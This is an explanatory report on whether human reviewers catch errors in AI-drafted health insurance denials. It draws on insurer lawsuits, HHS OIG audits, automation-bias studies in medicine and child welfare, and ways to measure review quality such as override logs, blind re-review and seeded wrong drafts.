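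The second report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), deals with admission to skilled nursing facilities. Insurers reversed 95% of the denials that people appealed, according to AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The inspector general concluded that some patients were at first refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

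These findings show how often insurers refused requests and reversed those refusals. They do not attribute the refusals to AI and are poor evidence about its role. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, and the Minnesota court accepted this because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to contradict it. So some of UnitedHealth's highest denial rates are for kinds of facility where nobody has shown that the disputed tool is used. The reports also concern requests for admission, while the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is largely about when to end a stay.

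Federal rules already required a health care professional to review every medical denial in these plans. If insurers followed that rule, a professional had approved nearly all the denials that the insurers later reversed. New evidence may explain many of the reversals, since hospitals often send records on appeal that they left out the first time. Still, requiring professional review did not ensure that the first decision was right, with or without software.

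### What carries over to drafted decisions

Cigna's PxDx matched codes, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecast a date. Neither tool read a patient's whole file and drafted a decision with reasons, as a language model can. The lawsuits are therefore not evidence of how reviewers treat such drafts, and a ruling against either insurer would not show that drafting is unsafe.

Insurers that give reviewers model drafts could keep much the same working conditions as with earlier tools. Cigna counted how many cases each doctor cleared, and naviHealth reportedly measured staff against the software's forecast. An insurer using drafts could similarly rank reviewers on speed or ask them to explain each disagreement with the model. Either practice would give reviewers a personal reason not to overrule the model, though they would keep the formal power to do so.

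PxDx applied to bills of a few hundred dollars because a proper review of such claims was too expensive. A language model could cheaply read the records behind every one of them. This could help patients like van Terheyden, whose test result was in his medical record, where a reviewer could have found it. It could equally give insurers a cheap, individual-looking reason to deny claims that they used to pay without checking. A PxDx denial looked poorly supported to anyone who asked how it was made, whereas a draft that cites four therapy notes looks as if someone considered the case carefully.

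A fluent model summary may also lead a reviewer to believe sincerely that he has assessed a patient when he has not. A doctor signing 50 mismatched codes could hardly believe that he had assessed 50 patients. Mello and colleagues raise this concern in their 2026 analysis, warning that reviewers may anchor on what an AI tool has prepared. They infer the risk from research in medicine and do not present it as something measured at an insurer.

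Insurers do not publish how long their reviewers spend on cases that end in denial, as Mello and colleagues point out. Cigna's scorecards suggest that at least some companies could easily produce such figures. The public knows the average review time for PxDx only because someone showed reporters the documents, and there is no comparable figure for any insurer's reviewers working from a language model's drafts.

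### Drafted rulings in Nevada

A public agency in Nevada offers a closer parallel to the review of drafted decisions. People denied unemployment benefits there can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. In 2024 the state approved a contract worth about $1.4 million with Google for a system based on a language model. In September of that year, Gizmodo reported that the model would apply the unemployment rules to the hearing transcript and case documents and draft a ruling. The referee would check the draft before issuing it.

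This is nearly the same arrangement as a drafted insurance denial, except that the referee has already conducted the hearing. She has heard the worker explain why he left his job, so she can compare the draft with her own memory and perhaps with an opinion she has already formed. An insurer's reviewer usually first learns about the case from the model's summary. The referee would therefore have a better chance of noticing an omission from the draft than a reviewer who never opened the nursing notes.

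State officials told Gizmodo that the model could write in about five minutes a ruling that might take a referee several hours. That estimate covers only the writing, not how long a referee needs to check the draft against the transcript, how often the drafts are wrong, or how many of the errors referees catch. Gizmodo's article appeared before the planned launch and contains no results from live cases.

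Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these appeals, doubted that the state would save much if referees reviewed the rulings thoroughly, because a thorough review takes time. They also worried that if the model invented a fact and the referee signed the ruling without noticing, a judge might have no power to correct it. A worker who loses can go to court, but the court generally has to accept the referee's findings of fact.

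## Do reviewers catch the errors in a model's draft?

No study seems to have measured how often coverage or claims reviewers catch errors in a model's draft, and insurers' ordinary records have not provided that figure either. A simple experiment could measure this catch rate by giving working reviewers a batch of files with drafts, making some of the drafts wrong, and calculating the share of wrong drafts that the reviewers correct. Stanford researchers quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* report that no studies have compared how often reviewers deny requests, or deny them wrongly, with and without AI.

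The available evidence comes from people in related jobs, mostly doctors. They let through a large share of a machine's errors in experiments, but in ordinary work they have often ignored or rewritten its output.

### Drafted replies to patients

The experiment closest to reviewing a drafted denial comes from primary care. Some American health systems now use a language model to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the error.

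The doctors missed two thirds of the wrong drafts on average, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one addressed them all. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited. Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

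These figures show that reviewers can edit a draft without correcting its error. If the range describes the four wrong drafts, between seven and nine doctors sent each one unchanged. At least 13 left each error in place, so each time at least four doctors edited the draft and still sent the mistake. An insurer that counted edits would have recorded those doctors as active reviewers.

PcMED Project notes that 90% of the doctors surveyed agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Reviewers' confidence in a drafting system is therefore poor evidence that they are catching its mistakes.

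The study was small, with 20 doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, and no patient would have been harmed by a bad reply. All of the doctors worked from drafts, so nobody can tell how many would have made similar mistakes writing from scratch. Errors were also common, at four in 18 drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports another test, on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of a model's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, about one draft in 14 would be dangerous, and a doctor might be less alert when it came.

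Still, the task resembles claims review. The doctor received finished text about a patient he did not know and could send it unchanged. Some of the errors were also omissions, like the fall missing from the stroke patient's summary. The reviewer at her insurer has a harder search, because her file runs to 140 pages and a portal message is usually short. But he may take more care over refusing payment than a doctor takes over a message in a simulation. One third is the closest figure to a measured catch rate for drafts, but it would be rash to apply it to any insurer.

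### Wrong advice from a language model

In other experiments, doctors received a model's advice and wrote their own answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. That is twelve and a half minutes a case, almost the same time as the invented insurance reviewer gets. The doctors could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

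Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group named the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, which is a large drop but still a majority. Some of the doctors may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

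The trial in Pakistan had no group that worked without a model, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals did include that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that correct AI advice in the simulation greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that a wrong suggestion can lead clinicians to abandon a correct answer they would have reached alone.

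A study of rare blood diseases is often cited for the same point but supports it less well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five cases each. The doctors diagnosed each case first from the admission record alone, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The model's lists helped less experienced doctors considerably and specialists hardly at all.

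When the list omitted the right diagnosis, which the researchers called a biased response, most of the gains disappeared. The odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times higher, and showing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The 46-fold estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900. The outcome also combines doctors who kept the same answer with doctors who gave up a better one. A list without the right diagnosis could hardly have led anyone to it, so much of the result may be a lack of help rather than harm.

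The doctors rated the model's information as less useful when it was wrong, but they gave those ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that anyone spotted the error in time.

### The mistakes doctors would have made anyway

Someone who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions that the doctor could not see.

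The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). In another 47 consultations, the suggestion was wrong but hidden, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). The cases were hard, and doctors and software tended to make the same mistakes, so overreliance doesn't explain all of the 57%.

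After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion was associated with an increase of 17 percentage points in matching errors. The confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 37, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses from 62% to about 75%. An exploratory analysis found that the assistant lowered accuracy in the easiest quarter of cases. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

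The hidden suggestions are the most useful part of this study for insurance because they provide a comparison. When a reviewer approves a wrong denial, a colleague with no draft might have denied the same claim because the hospital sent poor records or the criteria were unclear. Only the errors beyond those reviewers would make without a draft can be attributed to it. The drafting experiment in primary care had no such comparison, so its two-thirds figure measures how many errors survived review, not how many the drafts caused.

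The comparison is less reassuring in the stroke patient's case, though, because an unaided reviewer would have had to work from the file itself and would not necessarily have repeated an omission in a summary.

### An older experiment with mammograms

Much of the concern about automation bias in medicine predates language models. In a well-known 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions on the screen. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

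The figure is striking because these were specialists doing their own kind of work. But the experiment compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, so the fall does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestions. Right suggestions probably raised their accuracy a little. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, and a clinic would be unlikely to use a system that was wrong in 30% of cases. Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment among others in *Augmentation or erosion* and treats evidence from simulated reading as a signal for further research. He concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance on AI is.

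Experience may reduce the problem. A 2026 simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias. The study included only about 20 residents, so the size of that effect is uncertain. An insurer therefore has some reason to prefer experienced reviewers, but no reason to assume they will catch every error.

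### A faulty score in child welfare

The strongest field evidence on the other side comes from a software fault. Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

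For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often using a zero where the family's records contained something else. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was a mistake, a modest difference. They went along with most of the wrong labels, though they may have had other good reasons to investigate some of those families.

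Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Later visits suggest that they were right. Of the cases investigated, social workers accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, but only 15% of the others.

This error was similar to the one in the stroke patient's draft. The software had left worrying facts out of its calculation, which made the family look safer than it was, but the facts were still in the records. Many of the workers evidently found them or heard something equally worrying on the phone. The workers showed no comparable tendency to discount scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

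De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had information from the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations because they analysed past decisions and could not vary the conditions. A "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have calculated from the right data, which does not establish that a child was in danger.

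The tool showed workers only a number. The researchers also suggest that displaying the facts behind the number might have helped workers notice the fault, or might have led them to trust the display and stop examining the original records. A drafted denial that summarizes the file gives an insurance reviewer that kind of display.

Officials who disagree with a machine do not always correct its errors, and they may override its advice more often in one direction, or for one group of people, than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received some sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often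 for black defendants than for white ones. A claims reviewer with a savings target might likewise scrutinise drafts that grant expensive care and approve denials with little checking.

### Drafts that clinicians left unused

Clinicians mostly did not use drafted replies when hospitals tried them with real patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. For each message with a draft, clinicians could start with the draft or with a blank reply. On average, they started with the draft 20% of the time. Pharmacists in primary care did so for 44% of their replies, compared with 15% for primary care doctors and other practitioners in the same group.

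Other hospitals had similar results. Hu and colleagues list one pilot in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and another in which they used 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. In the second pilot, clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always edited those they used.

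Some edits were substantial. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain, which the physician replaced with a 59-word reply. In another example, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second.

The 2.6% from a live pilot can't be compared directly with the 35% to 45% from the simulation, because the first is a share of all drafts and the second a share of wrong ones. The gap therefore doesn't show that doctors are more careful when patients are real. The pilots measured use and editing, so their figures don't show how many errors clinicians caught. At Stanford, "use" meant clicking the option to start with the draft. A clinician who clicked it may have rewritten every line, and one who chose the blank reply may have read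 the draft first and repeated its mistake.

Clinicians also had reasons to reject accurate drafts. In Garcia and colleagues' survey, some complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy. A doctor who wants to send two lines may find it quicker to type them than to cut down a long draft. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

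The low use of these drafts may therefore be a poor guide to how reviewers will treat better ones. A doctor who dislikes a clumsy draft writes the reply himself, which gives some protection against the draft's errors. The Stanford pilot used GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken. An insurer that buys a current model will get drafts that reviewers are much happier to use. Fewer of them will be wrong, but reviewers may also give the wrong ones less attention.

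### What separates the laboratory from the field

The results differ partly because of who took part and how much they cared. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. People on that site earn more by finishing quickly. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When studies did find the bias among experts doing a realistic task, the evidence for it was much weaker.

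This is a useful corrective, although the survey covers few studies and its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. It also cannot account for the results of the newer medical experiments. Expertise and a familiar task help, but the primary care doctors in the simulation reviewed the sort of messages they answer every week, and most of them still missed most of the errors.

The type of judgement matters too, though researchers disagree about how. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias have mostly used tasks whose answer is knowable in principle, such as a diagnosis, while studies in which people ignored algorithms have mostly involved forecasts. The 2025 survey found that most of its studies showing automation bias were about forecasts, and suggests that the greater difficulty of forecasting can increase the bias. A claim for more rehabilitation involves both kinds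 of judgement. Whether the stroke patient fell on day 12 is a fact the reviewer can look up, but whether she can safely continue therapy at home is a forecast. Neither theory clearly predicts how he will respond to a draft that gets the forecast wrong because it omits the fact.

Access to other evidence probably explains more. The Allegheny workers heard a caller describe the child's situation and had the county's records at hand. The Stanford clinicians were answering messages from patients of their own clinics. Both groups had information that the machine had not supplied, and could notice when its output did not fit. The doctors in the simulations had only the experiment's materials. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently.

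Disagreeing also took more effort in Allegheny than in the Stanford pilot. A Stanford clinician could reject a draft with one click and type a short reply. Allegheny workers had to go to a supervisor to reject a mandatory label, and they still did so in about a third of cases, so extra effort does not always stop people from disagreeing. But it can discourage them even when the stakes are trivial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

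### Where an insurance reviewer fits

An insurer's reviewer shares some conditions with each group. Like the Allegheny workers, he makes real decisions for a living and can consult the original records. People have caught serious omissions under those conditions. He also has professional duties, and in many American states his name appears on the denial.

In other respects the reviewer is more like the doctors in the simulations. He knows only what the draft says about the patient unless he reads the file, whereas a call worker learned about the family by answering the phone.

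Disagreeing with a draft will usually take a reviewer more work than agreeing, because they have to find their own grounds, replace the draft's reasons and perhaps justify the change to a manager. The child welfare result suggests that a determined professional will sometimes do this, but the annotation experiment suggests that the extra work will make reviewers disagree less often.

Some people who handle claims are also less equipped to catch errors than any of the doctors in these experiments. Mello and colleagues note that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical expertise and face extreme time pressure, and may struggle to detect errors in an AI system's output. The stroke patient's reviewer is a clinician, but a clerk who checks a summary before it reaches him may not know that a fall at night matters.

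How many errors reviewers catch will depend at least as much on the kind of error as on the kind of reviewer. Reviewers would probably catch more than a third of the drafts with a plain contradiction on the page. But people dealt best with omissions in the study where they had their own source of information. So for an omission like the missing fall, the laboratory studies seem the better guide, unless the reviewer routinely opens the nursing notes.

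The experiments are also short. A doctor who reviews 18 drafts in a study has little time to learn that the system is usually right, whereas a reviewer with 40 cases a day would see some 200 drafts in his first week. If nearly all of them are sound, he will have good reason to trust the drafts in general, but he will still let the rare bad one through. The Allegheny data are somewhat reassuring because they cover more than a year after the tool was introduced. But those workers had learned the job without it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would have done as well. Insurers will face the same question as they hire reviewers who have never assessed a claim without a draft.

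## Can override rates and review times reveal a rubber stamp?

How often reviewers change a draft, how long they spend on each case and how many denials are upheld on appeal can all look the same for a careful team and for one that approves almost every draft. An insurer that wants to show its human review is meaningful will probably still start with these figures, because it already has them.

### Ten changed drafts in a thousand

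The override rate is the share of all drafts that reviewers change. It depends on the model as well as the reviewers. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

share of decisions still wrong after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In the override rate, *ec* is the share of drafts whose errors reviewers correct, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share in which they introduce errors. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 draft denials.

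| Situation | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts changed | Total overridden | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers (*e* = 1%, *c* = 90%, *f* = 0.1%) | 10 | 9 | about 1 | about 10 | about 2 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers (*e* = 20%, *c* = 5%, *f* = 0) | 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| Good model, changes made at random (*e* = 1%, *c* = 10%, *f* = 10%) | 10 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 108 |

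The careful and the inattentive reviewers both have an override rate of about 1%. The careful ones leave one patient wrongly refused and approve one claim that the policy doesn't cover, while the inattentive ones leave 190 patients wrongly refused.

A high override rate is no better evidence of careful review than a low one. Someone who changes every tenth draft without reading it overrides ten times as many as the careful team, but leaves 108 wrong decisions where there would have been ten without review. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers fix more wrong drafts than they spoil correct ones, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the model is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers who catch 90% of its errors still add more errors than they remove if they also change 1% of the correct drafts. This comparison counts all errors equally, but paying for a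 week of unnecessary care is usually less serious than refusing a week that a patient needs.

Checking whether overrides were correct can catch bad changes but not missed errors, because a log of overrides doesn't record the errors reviewers let through. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at override quality, along with escalations, near misses and whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. Checking override quality would expose the random changes, since 99 of the 100 were mistakes. But it would rank the inattentive team above the careful one, because all ten of the inattentive team's changes were right, compared with nine out of ten for the careful team.

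The ICO's *Human review*, which is UK guidance, calls for such a log, with the reasons for each override. The log is still useful, especially if the insurer assigns drafts at random, so that each reviewer gets about the same share of wrong ones. If one reviewer then changes 40 of 1,000 drafts and a colleague changes two, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Either the colleague is missing errors or the first reviewer is changing drafts that were right, and someone has to read the cases to find out which.

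Regulators have treated constant agreement with a model as a warning sign. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says the UK regulator thought such agreement should be flagged and should count against reviewers who cannot show they genuinely assessed the output. That condition matters because careful reviewers of a good model will also agree with it nearly all the time. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance sets no minimum override rate, which is sensible because reviewers could meet a minimum by changing correct drafts. They could also meet it by granting a patient only two of the seven days of care they need, which would count as an override but still be wrong.

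### What review times can rule out

Review time can show that a proper assessment did not happen. No doctor can consider a patient's records in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged on each PxDx denial. If a page holds 250 words and a clinician reads 250 words a minute, the stroke patient's 140-page file would take two hours and twenty minutes to read. A reviewer who approved the draft after two minutes would have had time to read only about two pages, even if he ticked a box confirming that he had considered the file.

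The minimum review time varies with the type of case. A reviewer can confirm in seconds, without medical records, that a patient left the plan before the treatment. An insurer that compares review times should therefore separate denials for ended coverage from denials on medical grounds.

Average review times can also mislead. The stroke patient's reviewer could average twelve minutes by spending two minutes on each of thirty cases and 42 on each of the other ten. If he picks the ten that most need review, this may be better than giving every file twelve minutes. If he picks them by draft length, thirty patients have had almost no review. The insurer needs to know the time spent on each case and have some idea of why the reviewer spent longer on some than others.

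Once a review exceeds the minimum time needed, its length provides little evidence of the reviewer's judgement. The recorded time can include interruptions such as phone calls, and a slow reader can still miss an important fact. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An insurer might therefore mistake shorter review times for carelessness, or reviewers' greater confidence for improvement.

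A reviewer could also easily meet a minimum time by leaving the file open. A record of which pages he opened is better evidence, because it can show that he never reached page 96. If he did reach it, the record can't show whether he took in what the nurse wrote.

### Why appeals do not give an error rate

Appeals seem more informative because someone looks at the denial again. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore overturned about 9% of all denials on appeal, or some 380,000, at least in part.

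The true error rate could be far higher than 9%, because 88.5% of the denials were never appealed. Those denials would add almost nine percentage points to the total if one in ten was wrong, and 35 if four in ten were. The rate could also be lower, since some of the overturned denials may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had at the time.

*Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence guide from the health research association AcademyHealth, warns against applying the overturn rate to denials that nobody contested, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But some people with strong cases never appeal. A letter that cites four accurate therapy notes may persuade the stroke patient not to appeal, even though her case is strong. More persuasive letters could therefore improve the insurer's appeal figures by reducing appeals, without making any decision more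 accurate.

Writers on this subject often confuse reversal rates on appeal with error rates. In *The AIgorithm That Said No*, Dinerstein (2026) rightly observes that the two do not correspond directly, but in a footnote compares an audit finding about all denials with an 80% "error rate" for UnitedHealth's algorithm, a figure that seems to come from appeals.

Insurers argue that many reversals result from better paperwork. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, a Becker's article, reports that the industry association AHIP complained that the inspector general's June 2026 reports ignored missing documentation and other administrative reasons for denials. The objection is fair, and KFF makes the same allowance. If the hospital had never sent the nurse's note, a reviewer who denied the extra days might have done nothing wrong, and a reversal after the note arrived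 would not show that he made a mistake.

But new evidence on appeal doesn't prove that the old evidence was inadequate. In one case the inspector general examined, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later after her doctor appealed and sent more information. A panel of physicians found that the original request had contained enough to justify the scan. Likewise, if the stroke patient won the extra days with her letter about her fall, the insurer might record new information as the reason, even though the nurse's note had been in the file from the start.

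Reversal rates also depend on the people who decide the appeals. The 95% reversal rate that HHS OIG found was for skilled nursing facilities, where patients had appealed 18% of denials. Its companion report found a rate of 43% for rehabilitation hospitals, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. An insurer at 14% may make few mistakes, or its appeal reviewers may defer to the first decision. The figures don't show which is true, because the insurers decide the appeals themselves.

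Appeals are still a good way to find out what kind of mistake is happening. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* asks organisations that take automated decisions to record when people contest them and whether the outcome changes, and to consider amending the system if outcomes change regularly. After five successful appeals about falls that the summaries had omitted, an insurer would know to check other summaries for missing falls, but not how many other patients had lost out.

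### The 2022 audit

To estimate how many denials are wrong, someone has to examine a random sample that includes denials nobody disputed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It drew 250 prior authorisation denials from the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed each file, and a physician also read the records when the case depended on medical need.

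The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. Within three months, the insurers had reversed some of these wrong denials, equal to 2.8% of all denials. On those estimates, about four in five of the wrong denials still stood when the auditors asked for the files.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how many reversals correct real mistakes. According to the audit, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or 5.7%. If 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed, perhaps half of the reversals corrected a decision that had been wrong on the original file. The comparison is loose because the years differ, the audit counted only reversals within three months, and the interval around 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%.

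The method may have understated the problem. The auditors accepted a denial if a single physician judged the care unnecessary, but if the physician thought the care necessary, they counted the denial as wrong only if a panel of three agreed. They also had only the records the insurers supplied, so they could not know if something relevant was missing.

Insurers can, however, dispute what the audit counted as wrong. One plan refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the physicians considered the walker necessary. But the inspector general could not say whether Medicare would have considered every such denial improper, because Medicare's guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, blamed incorrect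 denials mainly on unclear advice from Medicare, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). A reviewer who applied the plan's walker rule would have approved a wrong denial however carefully he read the file, because the mistake was in the rule.

Other denials look more like the example of the missing fall. One insurer refused Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the request included them. A reviewer could have caught the error by opening the file.

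The audit measured whether patients were entitled to care under Medicare's rules, not whether they were harmed. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study that found nH Predict reduced coverage of care after hospital stays by 13%, mostly by shortening long stays, with no increase in deaths or readmissions. Some patients may therefore do well without care they were entitled to. But deaths and readmissions are crude measures, and would miss a patient who fell at home and became too frightened to walk.

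The audit's 13.3% is the share of denials that were still wrong after whatever review the insurers carried out. It isn't an error rate for model drafts, because the denials date from 2019, before insurers had language models to draft decisions. An insurer that had a similar audit of its drafted denials could combine it with its override log to estimate how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers changed ten of 1,000 draft denials, and auditors found that 13% of the other 990, about 129, were wrong. Even if all ten changes were right, the reviewers caught only ten of 139 wrong drafts, or about 7%.

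### Reviewing again without the draft

An insurer can improve on the inspector general's audit by running its own without telling the reviewers the original outcome. The federal auditors knew that every case was a denial, and they checked the insurer's stated reasons. In a blind re-review, a second clinician receives the complete file without the draft, the summary or the outcome and decides the claim from the beginning, and the insurer compares the two decisions. If the sample includes drafts the first reviewer changed as well as drafts he approved, the insurer can estimate *e*, *c* and *f* together.

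Two competent clinicians will sometimes disagree about whether a patient can safely go home, so a disagreement does not prove that the first reviewer was wrong. The insurer can measure ordinary disagreement by giving some files to two clinicians who work without the draft. If they disagree on 8% of cases, while a clinician without the draft disagrees with the original decisions on 20%, the extra 12 points suggest that the drafts are influencing outcomes. A panel can then settle the disputed cases.

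This takes a lot of time when errors are rare. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all prove correct, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its decisions are wrong. Reading 300 files as long as the stroke patient's would take about 700 hours. Many insurers may not be ready to do this, since the researchers quoted by Stanford Health Policy found that many lack robust processes for monitoring the accuracy of their AI tools.

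### Planting wrong drafts

An easier way to measure the catch rate is to give reviewers some drafts that the insurer knows are wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes measuring the share of deliberately seeded flaws missed by people who review AI agents' work at AI developers. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests something similar, "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, but doesn't make clear when reviewers should receive that information.

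To build a test from the stroke patient's case, the insurer would leave the nurse's note on page 96, remove the fall from the summary and have the model draft a denial. Reviewers who granted the seven days would have caught the error. The insurer should also include drafts it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. This interval is narrow enough to refute a claim that they catch 90% of errors, but too wide to show whether a new training course has raised the rate from 20% to 25%. With 100 caught out of 500, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 24%. Both intervals assume that whether one planted error is caught is independent of whether the others are, which is doubtful if a few reviewers receive most of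 them.

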